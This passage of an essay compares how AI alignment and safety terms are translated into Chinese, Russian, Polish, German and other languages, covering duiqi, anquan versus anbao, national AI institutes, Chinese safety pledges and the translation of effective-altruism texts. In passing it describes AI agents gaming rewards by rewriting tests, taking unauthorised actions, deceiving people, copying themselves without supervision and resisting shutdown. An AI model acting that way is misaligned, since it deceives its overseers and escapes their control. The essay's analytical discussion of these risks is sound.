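"Goal coordination" is clearer than "levelling". "Coordination of incentives" is more doubtful, because it builds into the name the theory that alignment works through incentives. A bonus can get a selfish manager to do what the owner wants, but the manager remains selfish. Many alignment researchers want the AI to have the right goals to begin with, so that it doesn't need such an incentive.

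*Soglasovanie* has a disadvantage of its own, because it can refer to two separate problems. *Метаэтические основания выравнивания искусственного интеллекта*, a paper by the philosopher Snetkov (2025), mainly uses *vyravnivanie*, at first with the English in brackets, to mean building moral values into AI to reduce existential risks. But it also uses *soglasovanie*, both for bringing AI into line with moral values and for reconciling people's conflicting moral intuitions. People could agree completely and still fail to build an AI that does what they agreed on. *Vyravnivanie* ("levelling") is a poor description, but it keeps the problem of building such an AI separate from the problem of getting people to agree.

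Snetkov also puts "levelled" in quotation marks when describing an AI system, perhaps because the adjective still sounds odd. Another option is to leave the term in English, as Muminova (2024), a philosophy student in Moscow, did in the title of a Russian conference paper, *The Alignment Problem: ценности и искусственный интеллект* ("values and artificial intelligence").

### Where *duiqi* came from

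Chinese already had a word for "alignment" in computing, *duiqi*, from *dui* (to match or face) and *qi* (even or level). Chinese word processors use it to label the buttons that align text to the left or right. Programmers use it for the way a computer arranges data in memory, and machine translation researchers use it for matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation. Staff at Chinese internet companies *duiqi* their plans with colleagues, much as English-speaking managers "get aligned", and *duiqi kelidu*, "align the granularity", is a well-known example of irritating office jargon.

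It isn't clear who first applied *duiqi* to the goals of AI, but it was the obvious choice for anyone used to translating computing texts. It also has nearly the same range of meanings as the English word, from straight margins to agreement at work, so Chinese translators avoided the Polish dilemma. But like "alignment", *duiqi* doesn't specify what the AI should line up with.

Chinese writers often use the more specific term *jiazhi duiqi*, "value alignment". In June 2023 the psychologist Liu Chao wrote that discussion of the subject was "in full swing". By then ChatGPT had made the engineering sense of alignment familiar, yet Liu explained the aim as preventing future catastrophes from powerful AI. Engineers from China also know the engineering sense. In *Value Compass Leaderboard*, a talk given in English, the Microsoft researcher Yi asked what developers were aligning models with, and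 mentioned following instructions, satisfying preferences and reducing risks.

Gan and Peng (2026), in *人工智能价值对齐的目标* ("The goal of AI value alignment"), define *jiazhi duiqi* as ensuring that an AI agent pursues values consistent with those people pursue. They insist that developers have to build it in from the start, not add it afterwards, which is Arbital's argument about bridges. The older sense has evidently survived in Chinese, at least among academics.

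The phrase has also spread from engineering to policy. In *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, Sun and Wang Jue call value alignment the dominant practical approach in the ethical governance of AI. *Humanistic Considerations in Value Alignment for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Models* reports that countries are beginning to look for technical ways to achieve value alignment, and asks what the standard should be when societies' values differ so much.

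### Is value alignment a pseudo-concept?

The sharpest Chinese attack on value alignment comes from an industry insider, Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute. Wang had defended the concept in an earlier article but called it a "pseudo-concept" in 2026. He begins with OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was supposed to have 20% of the company's computing power and four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. Wang thinks the concept itself was at fault, and gives three reasons.

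- Nobody can define the values. Wang cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that people's ultimate values, such as liberty, equality and security, conflict and have no common measure. Asking raters to score answers only hides the conflict.
- Humanity is not a single person whom anyone can represent. A few American companies write down values on everyone's behalf, which Wang calls "value ghostwriting".
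- Influence runs both ways. AI systems learn from people, but people who write with them also pick up their style. Wang reports that some teachers call such pupils "reheated humans".

Wang concludes that much alignment work is "theatre", which calms the public and investors without reducing the risk. Wang would replace alignment with deliberation, in which everyone affected keeps discussing what AI should do. Companies would have to say who drafted their statements of values and how they settle conflicts, and publish what they spend on alignment.

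Some of Wang's evidence is hard to check. For example, Wang credits Stanford and MIT researchers with finding that alignment training made models 8.3% to 14.7% worse at certain tasks, but doesn't name the paper. The three philosophical objections don't depend on such figures.

Zilan Qian, who published an English version of the essay, agrees with Wang that humanity is not a single subject and that alignment is not one-way. But Qian thinks alignment researchers do real and important work, and finds the word "theatre" too harsh. Qian also doubts that governments should deal only with harms that have already appeared, because making policy takes time and AI develops quickly. Another reader replied that Wang had identified legitimate frustrations but had not offered a better solution.

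Deliberation also doesn't solve the technical problem. Suppose a citizens' assembly agreed on how a medical chatbot should respond to patients who refuse treatment. Engineers would still have to make the chatbot behave that way, including in cases the assembly never considered. Wang's objections are stronger against companies that choose the values themselves than against the narrower aim of making an AI do what somebody has legitimately asked.

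Gan and Peng answer Wang's first objection more directly, by proposing a value that they think everyone shares. They call it natural justice and describe it with game theory. People should treat every similar encounter as one round of an endless game. They should cooperate in the first round, then reward cooperation, punish betrayal, and make amends if they betrayed others in the last round. Gan and Peng argue for this partly with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Wang uses the same idea to argue the opposite, because the executives and contractors who actually choose an AI's values know their own position. Reciprocity would also give little guidance to the medical chatbot, since a patient who refuses treatment hasn't betrayed anyone.

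### Is the objection to the word or to the idea?

Wang's one complaint about language is that alignment is "an engineering verb" that assumes a fixed target, whereas deliberation is a political one. That complaint applies equally to "alignment" and *duiqi*. The English version of the essay is also an AI translation, so it is a poor guide to the finer associations of the Chinese. In office speech, *duiqi* can mean that two teams adjust to each other, so the assumption that only the AI has to change does not come from the word. An objection to that assumption would fit the Polish *dostosowanie* better.

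English-speaking critics reach similar conclusions without the word *duiqi*. Smart and colleagues also complain that alignment researchers leave values undefined and seldom ask whose values they mean. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended conditions, and that well-aligned systems could still harm society. Some Chinese critics keep the word. Sun and Wang Jue warn of "reverse value alignment", in which AI systems deceive people about values and eventually impose their own, but their remedy is still a kind of *duiqi*, between humans and AI as two subjects. Xia Yonghong, in *人工智能伦理治理范式* ("The paradigm of ethical governance of AI"), replaces it with "value symbiosis", which is a different aim for AI, based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition, rather than a better translation of "alignment".

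The objection is therefore mainly to the idea. The Chinese habit of saying "value alignment" might still have some influence, because it draws attention to whose values an AI should have and away from whether it does what it is told. But English speakers use the same phrase, and Russell used it first.

There is no good evidence that any of these translations changed what readers believe about AI. To find out, researchers could give Polish readers copies of a short article that differ only in which of the four words appears, then describe the chatbot that helps its user commit fraud and ask whether it is aligned. They should also ask English readers, since the Twitter polls suggest that many of them would disagree with each other.

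### Reward hacking and corrigibility

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, as when a programming agent rewrites the tests so that its code passes. In English, "hacking" can mean either breaking into a computer or finding a clever shortcut. The Russian term that Makedonsky gives, *vzlom funktsii voznagrazhdeniya*, keeps only the first meaning, because *vzlom* is also the word for forcing a lock. The common Chinese term *jiangli heike* literally means "reward hacker", which refers to a person rather than an act. Both terms could make readers think of a security breach, although the system may only have exploited a badly written goal.

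Makedonsky suggests "opportunistic behaviour of the algorithm", caused by an incomplete statement of its goal. This puts the blame on the people who wrote the goal, where it often belongs. But the phrase is long, and to an economist "opportunism" suggests cunning, which a simple program can't have. A plain phrase such as "gaming the score" would suggest neither burglary nor cunning.

"Corrigibility" poses the opposite difficulty, since few English speakers use the word. In AI it means that a system accepts correction and doesn't resist when people change it or switch it off. Translators have no everyday metaphor to preserve, so they can build a term from its parts, such as Chinese *kejiuzhengxing*, "ability to be corrected", or Russian *ispravimost'*, "fixability". These terms are clear, but they describe what people can do to the system, as they might fix a faulty lift, and omit the system's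 willingness to let them.

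## What is lost where one word means both safety and security?

Chinese had no established word for "corrigibility", so translators could coin one, but for "safety" they already had *anquan*, which also means "security". *Anquan* is broader than either English word, whereas *duiqi* has nearly the same range as "alignment". A Chinese article on AI *anquan* may be about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, a hacker who steals the chatbot, or both. Some engineers fear that using one word for both could hide weaknesses in their systems, and foreign analysts disagree about what Chinese officials mean by *anquan*.

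### Two directions of harm

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by a system, and security is protection of the system against attack and misuse. In *Not All anquan Is the Same*, Xingyu Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, borrows a shorter version from the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming the system. Zhao admits that this definition is incomplete, but it works for most cases. A car that fails to detect a cyclist in fog has a safety problem, even if every part works as designed. A car that a thief can unlock by radio has a security problem, even if it drives perfectly.

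Engineers also have to calculate the two risks differently. Suppose a car has two sensors, each of which fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on the same trip with a probability of

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A second sensor makes a car much safer if the two fail independently, because the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances. But an attacker who can install malicious software on both sensors can make them fail together, so that calculation no longer applies. Safety engineers study hazards and failure rates, while security engineers ask who might attack, what they would want and how they could get in, and then often try to break in themselves.

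### The car and its update

Zhao's main example is a self-driving car that receives software updates over the air. Its developers have written a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe. They claim to have a countermeasure for every hazardous situation they have identified. The car is supposed to install only updates that carry the manufacturer's digital signature.

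An attacker bypasses the signature check and installs an update that changes a perception threshold, such as the confidence level a pedestrian detection must reach before the car brakes. This security breach invalidates the safety argument, because the car may now hit someone in a situation the developers thought they had covered.

Zhao worries that if the Chinese documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards is complete. They may not ask for an analysis of likely attackers, evidence that the signature check works, or controls on suppliers.

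This is plausible, but Zhao argues from cases like this one and doesn't measure how often reviewers make the mistake. English-speaking engineers also seem to need reminding that safety depends on security, even though they have a word for each. In 2013 Bloomfield and two colleagues published a paper with the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe", and later British government guidance stressed that a safety case is incomplete unless it considers security. Having two words could even make things worse if a company has separate safety and security teams and each leaves the update system to the other.

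Zhao replies that engineers have to separate the two problems before they can study how one affects the other. That is a good argument for making the distinction, but not proof that Chinese engineers fail to make it. A simple test would be to give Chinese reviewers the same safety case, with one word for both safety and security in half the copies and separate words in the rest, and compare how many in each group ask about the signature check.

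### *Anbao* for security

Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* for security. *Anbao* is already in use in diplomacy and policing. In 2022, for example, the Chinese embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies set up a joint *anbao* mechanism to protect people and projects. The word also combines easily with others. Cybersecurity, now *wangluo anquan*, would become *wangluo anbao*, and AI security would be *rengong zhineng anbao*.

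Zhao considers several alternatives. *Anfang* makes people think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras, so it is a poor fit for cryptography. A word based on confidentiality would leave out attacks that alter data or shut down a service. *Anquan fanghu*, "safety protection", explains the idea but is too long to build other terms from.

Reserving *anquan* for safety would also help safety engineers. Chinese has no clear name for safety in general, because *gongneng anquan* already means functional safety, a narrower field that deals with failures in electrical and electronic systems. Existing names for security are also inconsistent. Three national standards for cars use *xinxi anquan*, literally "information security", in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in their English ones.

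Zhao does not want to rename laws or standards. Authors would use the official name when citing one and the new term in their own analysis. They might write *xinxi anquan* at first and add that they will call it *xinxi anbao*. They would also give the English word in brackets at first use, and avoid *anquan* on its own in a title or abstract when they mean security. Journalists and officials could keep saying *wangluo anquan* to the public.

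The strongest objection, as Zhao concedes, is that the old usage is too established to change. *Anquan* appears in the names of laws, textbooks, degree courses and professional qualifications. Zhao answers that this makes the change more urgent, because the ambiguity gets built into review checklists and database fields, where no one is there to explain what the word means. New papers and courses could adopt *anbao* first, and if it doesn't save anyone trouble, people will stop using it.

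The two-track rule makes the change possible, but readers have to learn that *xinxi anquan* in a citation and *xinxi anbao* in the next sentence mean the same thing, and anyone searching the literature will need both terms. The change would help most in fields such as self-driving cars, where authors constantly discuss safety and security together, while a cryptographer who writes only about security has little reason to switch.

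Another objection is that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term. Zhao points out that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" didn't either, and likes the association with public protection because security involves more than cryptography and software bugs.

### German, Russian, French and Japanese

German *Sicherheit* and Russian *bezopasnost'* also cover both meanings. Engineers usually add another word to specify which they mean, as Chinese engineers do. In German, *funktionale Sicherheit* is functional safety and *Informationssicherheit* is information security. To contrast the two, many German engineers write "Safety" and "Security" in English. Germany's car industry has long worked to international safety standards, so sharing a word doesn't prevent good safety engineering.

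French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but industries use them differently. In nuclear power, *sûreté* means the safe operation of the plant. In aviation, it means protection against terrorism and other deliberate attacks, while *sécurité* means the safety of flying. A second word therefore helps only if people agree on what it means, and Chinese could have the same problem if some authors chose *anbao* and others *anfang*.

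Japanese uses *anzen*, written with the same characters as the Chinese *anquan*, mainly for safety, and the borrowed *sekyuriti* for computer security. The separation isn't complete, because the term for national security is *anzen hoshō*.

### What countries call their AI institutes

English has separate words for safety and security, but speakers don't always distinguish them. In November 2023 the British government announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI models. On 14 February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute and emphasised national security and criminal misuse. Zhao cites the renaming to show that the words are not interchangeable in English.

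The institute's work still spanned both safety and security after its name changed. Its researchers helped study how well chatbots can persuade people, according to *Import AI 422* (2025) by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Dong (2026) notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that in August 2026 the institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cybersecurity tests. An agent that exceeds its permissions without any outside attacker is a safety problem by Bloomfield and Rushby's definition. The new name seems to reflect the government's priorities more than a complete change in the research.

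In 2025 the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, avoiding both "safety" and "security". France's institute, INESIA, has *sécurité* in its full name. Japan's transliterates the English as *AI sēfuti insutityūto* instead of using the Japanese word *anzen*, which makes the link with institutes abroad obvious.

In February 2025, China launched what it describes as its counterpart to these institutes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, the organisation's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), while its Chinese name puts development before *anquan* and calls it a research network. Development usually comes first in official Chinese slogans too, but an English reader sees safety first.

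### Does China worry about the same risks?

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, argues in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that Chinese scientists and officials increasingly share the concern that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Sheehan also warns that the Chinese word *anquan* can refer to such risks, to cybersecurity or to control of political content, and writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't settle the meaning.

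Sheehan's most important example is a Communist Party policy document from July 2024. Its official English version calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause is in a subsection on public security, along with disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards. AI-generated content comes up in a separate section. Sheehan concludes from this placement that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not censorship.

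That is better evidence than the English word "safety", but it is still unclear which threats are meant. The clause directly follows one on cybersecurity. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while a commentary in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology".

Other Chinese statements don't depend on *anquan* at all. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper warning that if AI improved itself until it far surpassed humans, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences telling the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. These statements show that some prominent Chinese scientists are worried, but they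 don't show that the government will act on their advice.

Clark went further than Sheehan in a headline, writing that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". The evidence was a study in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether about 20 Chinese and Western models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, deceive people, or copy themselves to other machines without human supervision. Clark found that these risks matched almost one to one with those American companies test for. The match can't be an accident of translation, because the tests define the risks by what a model does. But the headline uses "China" to mean one laboratory's researchers, and Clark noted that the study left out a test many Chinese companies run for whether a model follows Party doctrine.

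The China Media Project (2025), a research group, replies that such doctrine is central to what the Chinese state means by AI *anquan*. Its researcher Alex Colville examined standards that took effect in November 2025 and list 31 main *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions monthly. Ten of the 17 companies that signed an AI *anquan* pledge in December 2024 helped draft the standards.

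Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised government policy instead. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

The English term "AI safety" can therefore make Chinese rules look more like Western safety research than they are. For example, *anquan* appears twice in the Chinese title of a draft national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The translators wrote "Cybersecurity" for one and "Safety" for the other, but they explain that the standard is mainly about objectionable content, from pornography to criticism of the Party.

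Colville's evidence shows that AI *anquan* includes political censorship, but not that it excludes catastrophic risks. Sheehan would accept the first point, since Sheehan has described the same kind of censorship in China's earlier AI rules. The two are closer than the argument suggests. Colville (2024) had written that China's attitudes might be at a turning point when introducing an interview with Sheehan in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*.

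Zhao's proposal to split *anquan* in two would not settle this dispute, because the disagreement is about what counts as harm. A Chinese censor would see a chatbot that "undermines national unity" as a system harming its environment, so the problem would still be *anquan* and not *anbao*. English-speaking companies also use "safety" for filtering hate speech and other content.

### One pledge, two languages

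The China AI Industry Alliance's December 2024 pledge, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, is the clearest case of apparent agreement. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares it with the commitments leading AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024. Both include red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, and openness about what models can and can't do, and some of the wording is identical.

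Singer also found differences between the pledges. The Seoul companies promised to set limits on dangerous capabilities and decide what to do if a model crossed them. The Chinese pledge contains more about protecting data and infrastructure. A reader can see these differences in the English text without knowing anything about *anquan*.

In July 2025 CnAISDA published an expanded version in Chinese and English, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. The table shows some of its Chinese phrases beside the English wording from the earlier and expanded versions.

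| Chinese, 2025 | English, 2024 | English, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *anquan* commitments (title) | "Safety Commitments" | "Security and Safety Commitments" |
| *anquan* teams | "safety teams" | "security and safety teams" |
| *anquan* risk baselines | "safety risk baselines" | "security and safety risk baselines" |
| *anquan* governance (first commitment) | "safety governance" | "safety, security and governance" |
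| data *anquan* | "data security" | "data security" |
| infrastructure *anquan* | "infrastructure security" | "infrastructure security" |
| frontier *anquan* research | "frontier safety and security research" | "frontier safety and security research" |

Translators in 2025 usually wrote both "safety" and "security" where *anquan* could have either meaning. This is clumsy, but it doesn't overstate the Chinese text's commitment to safety. It can also mislead, as in "safety, security and governance", which sounds like three activities although the Chinese means the governance of *anquan*.

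One difference unrelated to *anquan* is that the Chinese text describes self-discipline as a key to gaining the trust of society, while the English has the trust of "the international community". The 2024 English similarly has "the global community". The translators evidently had foreign readers in mind.

The largest change is in the sixth commitment, on frontier research. In 2024 the companies promised to assess "security risks" that included bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Most English speakers wouldn't call any of these security risks, so the translators probably chose the wrong word for *anquan*. In the 2025 version, the companies dropped the list and promised to assess the risk that people will misuse AI. This commitment no longer mentions uncontrollable AI in either language, which matters more than the translation of *anquan* for judging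 whether Chinese companies worry about losing control of AI.

### The national framework

China's latest national guidance is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 prepared it under the guidance of the internet regulator and released it at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. The framework is not binding, but the law scholar Wen Yuheng expects regulators to use it as a yardstick, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

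The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) translates *anquan* as both "safety" and "security". On the title page, the word is "Safety" in the framework's title and part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The table of contents has "safety risks" throughout, but the principle of giving equal weight to development and *anquan* is translated as "development and security". The translators used "safety" for AI and "security" for networks and the state, so English readers see separate subjects where the Chinese has a single word.

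Chinese specialists also treat these subjects as related. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) compares AI *anquan* with "traditional" network and data *anquan*, and finds that AI's risks are more complex and the defences against them less mature. The shared word may encourage this grouping, but the institutions may too, since a cybersecurity committee wrote the national framework.

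"Safety" is still a fair translation in much of the framework. Its preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated, but also that AI systems have begun to improve themselves and might develop beyond human control. One of its principles is to prevent *shikong*, "loss of control", which is a safety concern rather than a cybersecurity one.

*Kekong*, "controllable", is less clear. The preface calls for AI to be *anquan kekong*, "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable". Sheehan notes that Party leaders had used a similar slogan for years, apparently to mean national control over the technology. A country could have complete control of that kind and still build a system that its engineers can't stop.

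Foreign readers should not read too much into small differences in the English wording. The framework's English version calls the same group of risks "secondary" in one chapter heading and "derivative" in another, although the Chinese word is the same in both.

After a summit in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests that they compare ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its human operators. Sheehan argues that officials prove little by saying they take a risk "very seriously", but that a detailed conversation often shows whether they have thought about it. Such a conversation would also be easier to interpret, because interpreters can translate a question about whether a model can copy itself to another server without having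 to decide whether *anquan* means safety or security.

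## Should alignment ideas be translated early, and does translation create local research?

A pledge can be reissued in better English, as the Chinese companies' *anquan* commitments were after seven months, but people's first impression of a whole set of ideas is harder to correct. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, worried about this when supporters of effective altruism, a movement from which alignment research has drawn many people, began translating its texts. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), he argued that most of this work should wait, and longest in Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic.

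### The case for waiting

Todd mainly feared lock-in. Many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mostly about "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, although its staff had often said that other careers usually did more good. Websites and newspaper articles stay online for years, so a mistake in a new language could hamper everyone who came later.

The introductory books were also out of date. *Doing Good Better*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, focused on charity and global health. By 2018 Todd cared more about careers, policy and catastrophic risks, and saw no point in taking the older message to new countries.

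Some Chinese translations of key terms had unwanted associations. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, *youxiao litazhuyi*, used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice. It also sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology, which the government might not like. One translation of "existential risk", *shengcun weiji* (生存危机, "survival crisis"), differs by one character from *shenghua weiji* (生化危机, "biochemical crisis"), the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*.

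Todd wanted people who knew both the movement and the local culture to write something new instead. A Chinese author might quote Mozi, who wrote about universal concern for others around 400 BC, where an English one would quote the philosopher Peter Singer. Organisers would begin with conversations, build a community of about 100 people, test written material on them and only then publish it. Todd defended the small numbers with a rough estimate that a committed person might put in 10 times as much effort as a casual supporter and use it 10 times as well, for 100 times the impact. Both factors of 10 are guesses, and the estimate doesn't cover how organisers would find such people, which a translated text might help with.

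### Who has to wait?

David Moss, one of the first to reply to Todd, thought that most of this was an argument against mass publicity, not translation. Moss knew leaders of small groups who only wanted a few texts to discuss in their own language, and who otherwise had to struggle through the English or do without. He also saw a tension between Todd's worry that ideas would lose their accuracy and his proposal that people around the world write their own versions, since a translation stays closer to the original. Todd answered that these writers would first learn the ideas thoroughly in person.

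The best evidence for lock-in came from the foundation that had introduced the movement to Germany and Switzerland. One of its members told Todd that German-speaking journalists still treated effective altruism as advice about donations, or as Singer's philosophy put into practice, and often quoted Singer's views on infanticide. Introductory books by MacAskill and Singer had come out in German, but much of the advanced material existed only in English.

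However, English-speaking readers also thought the movement was about donations, partly because of the same book, so the German translation didn't create the misunderstanding. The lack of German translations beyond the introductory books may have done more harm, because Germans who read no English can't follow *Doing Good Better* with the newer articles that correct it, as English speakers can.

An organiser of the Czech group cited its history as evidence that waiting may not be worthwhile. Todd replied that the Czechs had partly followed the suggested approach, since they had started with native Czech speakers who already knew the English material. The organiser answered that building personal connections first was expensive, because going to a conference in Oxford would have taken more than a month's disposable income from an academic salary. People at the centre of the movement also tended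 to judge newcomers by how well they spoke English, which university they had attended and whom they knew. The Czechs best able to adapt the ideas could just as easily have founded a company or gone into finance, and might have lost interest while they waited.

A Chinese reader living in the West saw arguments for and against early translation. Ideas are hard to establish even in a small group without something in writing, but the first Chinese members would probably be students at elite universities and urban professionals, who could read the English. The reader also doubted that private conversations were safer than publishing in China, because missionary friends had described close police monitoring of their meetings about ten years earlier.

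Todd later accepted that the post might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures. Todd still thought a capable team of native speakers should come first, but now stressed that reaching new languages was very important.

### A word the newspapers chose first

In 2022 Konstantin Pilz was translating texts about longtermism into German. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and it leads many effective altruists to work on AI risk. Germans who searched for the word online found two major newspaper articles that made the idea sound unrealistic and potentially dangerous, but no explanation from a supporter.

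For *Germans' opinions on translations of "longtermism"*, Pilz (2022) paid people in Germany €2 each to rate seven possible names from 1 to 6, and received 32 usable replies. *Zukunftsschutz* ("future protection") scored highest as a name for the movement, with 4.4 against 4.0 for "Longtermism". The matching words for a supporter, *Zukunftsschützerin* and *Longtermistin*, scored 4.6 and 3.9.

*Zukunftsschutz* appeals partly because it sounds like *Klimaschutz*, "climate protection". The resemblance is also a weakness, because several respondents had already mistaken longtermism for environmentalism. One reader pointed out, and Pilz agreed, that the survey question gave the winning name an advantage by describing the movement as wanting more *Schutz*, "protection", for future generations. Another reader objected that the word names an activity, whereas longtermism is a moral view, and people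 can protect the future without holding that view.

The respondents also leaned slightly towards keeping the English word, with an average of 3.97 where 3.5 was neutral. The standard deviation was 1.49, so the margin of error is about

2 × 1.49/√32 ≈ 0.53.

This is more than the 0.47 by which the average exceeded neutral, so the preference could easily be due to chance.

Pilz kept "Longtermism" for a different reason. *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel* had already used it, and Pilz wanted people who looked it up to find something besides criticism. Journalists had caused the lock-in that Todd feared, without any translation by the movement. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who published a utilitarian ethics of the future in 1988, had already introduced a German term, *Langzeitverantwortung* ("long-term responsibility").

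The survey cost about €100 and took about five hours. The translations took roughly ten hours a week for three months, mostly for proofreading. The translator of an article on biological catastrophes had no training in the life sciences, so Pilz had to change most of the translation. When Pilz described the project that September, the texts were still unpublished and had no readers yet. Pilz concluded that scientific articles were worth translating but that introductions were better written in German from the start, close to what Todd had recommended.

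### The Czech edition of *The Precipice*

*The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is a book about threats to humanity's future, including misaligned AI. The Czech publisher Argo chose it for a non-fiction series and hired a professional literary translator, Anna, who had not come across effective altruism before. Anna says the work took 20 months from start to finish.

Anna translated the book alone between October 2020 and March 2021. Two Czech AI alignment and safety researchers, Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, sent comments in September, and editing, typesetting and printing took until May 2022. Kulveit helped most with the lyrical passages, where Anna had sometimes chosen an adjective or verb that wasn't quite precise. The longer scientific explanations had caused less trouble because she had known to research them. She also caught three errors in Ord's English text.

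Anna kept no glossary, since literary translators often prefer to choose a word afresh for each sentence. Then a member of the Czech group asked how the book translated a particular term, and Anna saw that a glossary would have helped others. Anna now advises local groups to ask the translator for one and to have experts available during the translation. Argo had planned to consult Kulveit only after it was finished.

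Czech alignment researchers were active before this book appeared in Czech. Kulveit was already working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Czech association had existed since at least 2018. Their knowledge, gained through English, made an accurate Czech edition possible. Translating the book did bring the association one new worker, Anna, who got in touch after finishing the translation and later took a part-time job there. The organisers held two public debates about the book that June, but Anna gives no sales figures.

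### Paying for translations

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, thought translation into most languages should no longer wait. In August 2022 it offered to pay for translations of online articles, podcasts and videos about AI safety and related subjects. It agreed with Todd that politics made some languages risky, but it saw no reason to hold back in French, Spanish or Japanese. Eli Rose, who ran the programme, compared a translator to a miniature copy of the author. Translating an article is easier than writing one, and a translator can pick the best article out of a hundred. Rose admitted that someone would still have to distribute the translations, and that readers without English would struggle to find jobs or events in the movement.

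An earlier trial in Portuguese had compared professional translators with bilingual members of the movement. An intern judged the translations without knowing who had done them and found the best work of each group about equally good. This was weak evidence, since the trial had one judge and only a few translators. Pilz's experience with the biology article suggests that knowledge of the subject matters too.

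By November 2023 Open Philanthropy had made around 40 translation grants totalling about $950,000, or roughly $24,000 each. It then closed the programme to part-time translators and invited applications from people who would work full-time, hire translators and check their work. Its stated reason was that its team was too small to manage so many grants, not that the translations had failed. It announced its spending but not how many people had read the translations. Automatic translation has since made a first draft much cheaper, though someone still has to check it and find readers.

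In November 2022, an organiser in Germany who had previously adapted British and American knitting patterns for German customers advised translators to decide whom they hoped to reach and what those people might do next before choosing a text. One introduction to effective altruism, for example, compares the $8 billion a year that the United States spends on preventing pandemics with about $280 billion on counterterrorism. German readers may need figures for Germany rather than the American amounts converted into euros.

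The choice of terms also depends on what readers will do next. Keeping "longtermism" will help readers who are likely to continue in English, but those who will read nothing else on the subject may be better off with a German word. Likewise, translating an introduction to a course taught in English is useful mainly for attracting attention and briefing journalists, since everyone who can take the course could have read the original.

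### The Peking University survey

Chinese was missing from Open Philanthropy's list of suggested languages, and Todd had wanted it to wait the longest. Researchers in China were by then producing their own work on alignment. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, reviewed the whole field in English. Most of them worked at Peking University, with co-authors in Hong Kong, Britain and the United States. They gave alignment four goals, whose initials spell RICE:

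- Robustness means that a system keeps behaving as intended in unusual situations and under attack.
- Interpretability means that people can understand the system's internal reasoning, which matters because a dishonest system could pass a test of its behaviour.
- Controllability means that people can supervise the system, correct it and switch it off.
- Ethicality means that the system respects human norms and values.

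The survey also divides the work into two halves. Forward alignment is training a system to meet a set of requirements. Backward alignment is checking how well the trained system meets them, regulating its use, and revising the requirements for the next round of training.

CoinRun, a simple video game, can illustrate the cycle. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Moving the coin to test the agent is backward alignment. The developers might then require the agent to fetch the coin wherever it is, and train it on levels with coins in many places, which is forward alignment. Backward alignment also includes laws and audits, so the survey's idea of alignment is much wider than Paul Christiano's, which concerned only what a system tries to do.

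The Chinese version, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), came nine months after the English one and was presented at a computational linguistics conference in Taiyuan. It has four authors and 21 pages, and it refers readers to the English text for details. The table shows how it translates some of the terms.

| English term | Chinese version | Literal meaning |
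|---|---|---|
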